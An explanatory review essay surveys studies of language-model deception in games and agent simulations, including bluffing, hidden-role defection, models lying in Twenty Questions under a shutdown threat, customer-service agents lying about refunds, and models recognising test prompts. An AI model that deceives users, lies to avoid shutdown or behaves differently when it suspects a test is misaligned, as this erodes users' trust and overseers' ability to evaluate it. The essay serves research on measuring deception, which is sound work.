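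When all five agents ran the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal, but only 15.3 per cent in a game about shared effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. The agents had privately planned to break most of the announcements they broke, including more than 90 per cent in the games with the most breaking. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements.

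These plans are self-reported, as the researchers acknowledge. The procedure may also have encouraged them, because asking separately for an intended move and a planned announcement suggests that the two can differ. A planned false announcement is also not always an attempt to gain at someone's expense. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4 per cent of its announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. All five agents did better as a result, averaging 2.99 points each compared with 2.00 at equilibrium, but the purpose of the false announcements is unclear.

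Agents in that experiment had to announce something, but those in the simulation used by Shi, Zhang and colleagues in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* could also keep quiet. Agents running GPT-5.4 gathered resources for a settlement and wrote to each other freely. The prompts gave them goals as a story and never mentioned deception or strategy. Across 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent in one round), 28.65 per cent of messages were deceptive when all the agents had aligned goals, 21.65 per cent when their goals competed, and 19.31 per cent in mixed groups.

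Differences in planning partly explain why agents with the same goals sent each other the most deceptive messages. Among these aligned agents, rounds of impulsive deception outnumbered planned ones by 4.23 to 1, so many of their deceptive messages may have been mistakes or intentions that changed. Among competing agents, planned rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by 4.01 to 1. But competing agents often withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. Between 61 and 93 per cent of planned rounds contained no deceptive message, because the plan was to withhold information. A count of false messages therefore ranks the aligned agents as the most deceptive and misses most of the planned deception.

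### Whether the deception works

An agent can intend to mislead without being able to fool anyone. The simplest way to measure ability is to tell a model to deceive and see if it succeeds. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, did this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in two simple games against other models, and most of them succeeded almost every time. Pham also ran the games without the instruction. In one of them, models that chose to scheme succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. That figure leaves out the cases in which a model chose not to scheme, so it doesn't measure how willing the models were to do it.

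Fooling a group is harder than fooling one opponent. In Among Us, most players are crewmates doing tasks on a spaceship, while impostors secretly kill them. The players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote to eject suspects. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on this game that covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Players report their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so the benchmark can measure deception by its effect on those beliefs, without a judge to label lies.

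When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative scores for deceptive success, which suggests that discussion left the crewmates more suspicious of the impostors. Impostors still won games, since they can also win by killing crewmates and surviving. Larger open models were better than smaller ones at detecting impostors but no better at deceiving.

Mirakhor also compared win-based ratings with the belief measures, using matches between 20 models. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated at 0.81 with its skill at detection. Its rating as an impostor correlated at 0.47 with survival and only 0.22 with deceptive success. But with 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.60, so the data do not establish that survival matters more than deception. If every model deceives badly, there is also little difference in skill for the ratings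 to reflect. The negative scores are better evidence that these impostors mostly won by other means.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 1,100 games of Among Us. Impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of outright lies, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning. Language models can evidently mislead one other model in a short exchange, but there is much weaker evidence that they can mislead a group whose members share what they know.

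### What a licence to bluff changes

A model that bluffs very well in games may still be honest with users. In Coup, every opponent knows that a claim may be false, and Imran explicitly told the models in the prompt that they could bluff. A customer asking about a refund has not agreed to such rules.

Refusing to bluff is also bad play. In Kuhn poker, a second player who never bets the jack but otherwise follows the equilibrium strategy loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to an opponent who knows this and plays a best response, instead of winning 1/18. Whether a model bluffs in this game therefore doesn't show whether it has an honest character.

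Smith and colleagues raise a related problem with tests that use fictional scenarios. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt casting it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. It denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. An actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to fool the audience, and a model playing a card game may likewise be doing what it thinks the prompt writer wants.

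Many of the skills used in bluffing are also useful for deception outside games. A Coup player has to track what each opponent knows, pick a claim that the face-up cards don't rule out, judge when a challenge is unlikely, and stay consistent with earlier claims. A model hiding a mistake from a user would need to do much the same. The attention-based predictors in *The Point of No Return* worked to some extent across both Bluff and settings such as car sales, which is some evidence of overlap inside the model as well. But shared skills support only the claim that a model could deceive users, not that it would.

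The disagreement therefore comes down to whether a model distinguishes situations that allow deception from those that do not, and a game with a single set of rules cannot test that. Different experiments answer different questions:

| Question | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can the model deceive? | Tell it to deceive, then measure what the other party believes |
| Will it deceive when permitted? | Have it play a game such as Coup, or offer it a role that involves deceit |
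| Will it deceive when not permitted? | Give it a reason to lie where it knows that others expect honesty |

Many prompts neither permit nor forbid lying. Results from those prompts show what a model does when it has to work out for itself whether lying is allowed.

### The same game with a different story

Game scholars use the term "magic circle" for a space where a game's rules suspend ordinary social rules. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) argue that models recognise this space and behave differently in it. They therefore designed a hidden-role game that keeps the same rules and rewards across ten interchangeable stories. One is a fantasy quest, and others involve a hospital, an insurer, a power grid and a financial crisis.

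At the start of each mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. Defectors learn everyone's role and gain points by sabotaging the mission without getting caught. Players take turns playing cards in secret, discuss the results, and eventually vote on whom to accuse. Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models. The table shows how often some of the models chose to defect.

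| Model | Fantasy quest | Insurance | Financial crisis | All ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8% | 24% | 69% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 77% | 87% | 80% |
| Average of all 12 models | 40% | 14% | 46% | 28% |

The story made a large difference, though not always in the direction the magic circle suggests. Qwen2.5 defected far more in the fantasy quest than elsewhere, but Gemma 3 12B defected far less there, and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually defected whatever the story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected in more than 2 per cent of its choices in only two stories, the fantasy quest and a crime story with the roles reversed, in which defecting apparently meant siding with undercover police. Its behaviour in the fantasy quest would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour as an insurer.

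Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically and lie outright. That is too strong for Claude, which rarely defected in the other eight stories. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the defectors' statements into outright falsehood, omission, influence and shifting blame. Outright falsehood made up at most 9 per cent of any model's successful deceptive statements, and 0 per cent for ten of the 12 models. These percentages depend on where the categories are divided, because a defector who shifts blame to an innocent player may also be making a false accusation.

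Whatever story LieCraft uses, its rules offer players the role of defector and reward those who take it, so the game measures how willing models are to deceive when the rules permit it.

### Changing what the prompt says about lying

Other experiments keep the story and change the instructions or the stakes. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 agents that competed for resources and announced whom they would attack on the next turn. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of agents bid for a client's business in 50 cases, each with private facts about the bidders' real abilities. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used Twenty Questions, in which a player thinks of an object and must answer questions about it truthfully. The experiment ran parallel branches of the same game and counted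 a model as deceptive if it denied its chosen object in all of them.

| Study | Models | What changed | What counted as deception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandary and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | explicit permission to lie, or no mention of it | an announcement that did not match the next action | 65% with permission, 44% without |
| Ying and colleagues | six, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | explicit permission to deceive, or no mention of it | at least one falsehood in a single bid, as judged by GPT-4o | average of 94% with permission, 88% without |
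| Taylor and Bergen | 18 | a reminder that lying is morally wrong, or none | a message that misstated the model's choice | significantly lower with the reminder in 8 models |
| Marioriyad and colleagues | Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o | a threat of shutdown, or a neutral prompt | denying the chosen object in every branch | 42%, 27% and 0% with the threat, none without |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because they count different things. The 44 per cent in Bhandary and colleagues' simulation includes every threat that an agent did not carry out, even though the agent may simply have changed its mind. These threats make up more than half of the figure. Promises of peace followed by an attack, a much clearer betrayal, made up 2 per cent of announcements or less, with or without permission. Permission mainly increased the share of announcements that named one target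 before an attack on another, from 17 to 34 per cent.

Bidders lied nearly as often without permission as with it, perhaps because they treat exaggeration as a normal part of selling. Twenty Questions is unusual among these games because lying breaks the rules, so its results are evidence of whether models will lie without permission. Two of the three models lied only when something important was at stake, but a shutdown threat in a guessing game also strongly suggests that the prompt is a test or fiction.

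*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer models. Four agents must each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth two points to an agent who gets it alone, and the fourth is a death room, where an agent loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is the death room, and no instruction permits or forbids lying. The informed agent doesn't need to deceive the others, because it can reveal the death room and still arrange to have a food room to itself.

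Eight models each took this role 49 times. Three language models labelled the messages without knowing who was informed, and a program combined the labels with the facts of the game. Overall, 73 per cent of runs were deceptive, with rates of 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition is broad and includes keeping silent, which was Grok's most common approach. But Claude Opus 5 suggested the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs. Only one of the 392 runs fell into the category for false statements about a room or the agent's own knowledge, so counting only lies would have made these models look almost entirely honest.

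Casey and colleagues then told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The models may have expected the other agents to ask questions, or may have taken the announcement as a hint to share the information. Adding that the death room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. This lack of response would be alarming in real life, but the agents may have regarded death as just another event in the game.

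The best evidence about models deceiving users comes from outside games. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) presents KnownLieBench, in which 18 models work as customer-service agents. In one example, a customer is owed a refund to their card, but the company would rather keep the money. The test first asks the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed. The model then handles the request with a private business incentive to refuse, with an instruction to lie, or with neither. The program counts a lie only if a GPT-5.1 judge quotes the agent's false claim.

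Some models rarely lied when they had only an incentive to, while others did so in several areas of business. Most lied substantially more often when told to. This setting is closer than any card game to the worry that models will deceive users, because the customer has every reason to expect the truth and the incentive comes from the company that deployed the model. But the same models did not play a bluffing game, so the results cannot show whether bluffing predicts this kind of lie.

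### The missing comparison

The most direct test would give the same model the same hidden fact and the same reason to lie in two conditions, one where bluffing is allowed and one where honesty is expected. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done exactly this. Bhandary and colleagues and Ying and colleagues compared giving permission with saying nothing about it, while Taylor and Bergen compared saying nothing with giving a moral reminder. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tests a wider range of prompts for investment agents, from an instruction to avoid deception to one that puts the objective ahead of honesty, but its per-model deception rates combine all the prompts.

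A simple version would need only one card. The model sees a jack and sends a message about it to another party. It gains two points if the other party believes the card is a king, and loses one if the other party checks and finds a lie. The chance of a check is the same in every condition, and the prompt states it. The conditions differ in a single passage:

| Condition | What the prompt says | What it measures |
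|---|---|---|
| Permission | both sides know that messages about the card may be bluffs | willingness when permitted |
| Silence | nothing about honesty | what the model assumes by default |
| Honesty expected | messages must be true, and the other party relies on them | willingness when not permitted |
| No incentive | as in the silent condition, but a lie earns nothing | false claims made by mistake |

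As in KnownLieBench, a separate question should first confirm that the model knows which card it has. With 400 decisions per condition, the standard error of each rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points. If a model never lied in the 400 decisions where honesty was expected, its true rate of lying there would probably be below 0.75 per cent.

If a model bluffed freely when allowed to but almost never lied when honesty was expected, its play in Coup would give little reason to distrust it elsewhere. If it deceived at similar rates in both conditions, it would be ignoring the other party's expectations. Testing many models would show whether those that bluff most are also the most likely to lie when honesty is expected, but with 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

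Even with a rule against lying, a card game is still a game, so the experimenter should repeat the test with an ordinary hidden fact, such as a fault in a used car the model is selling. It would also help to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the prompt looks like real use. Smith and colleagues asked this about prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, and the larger, newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.
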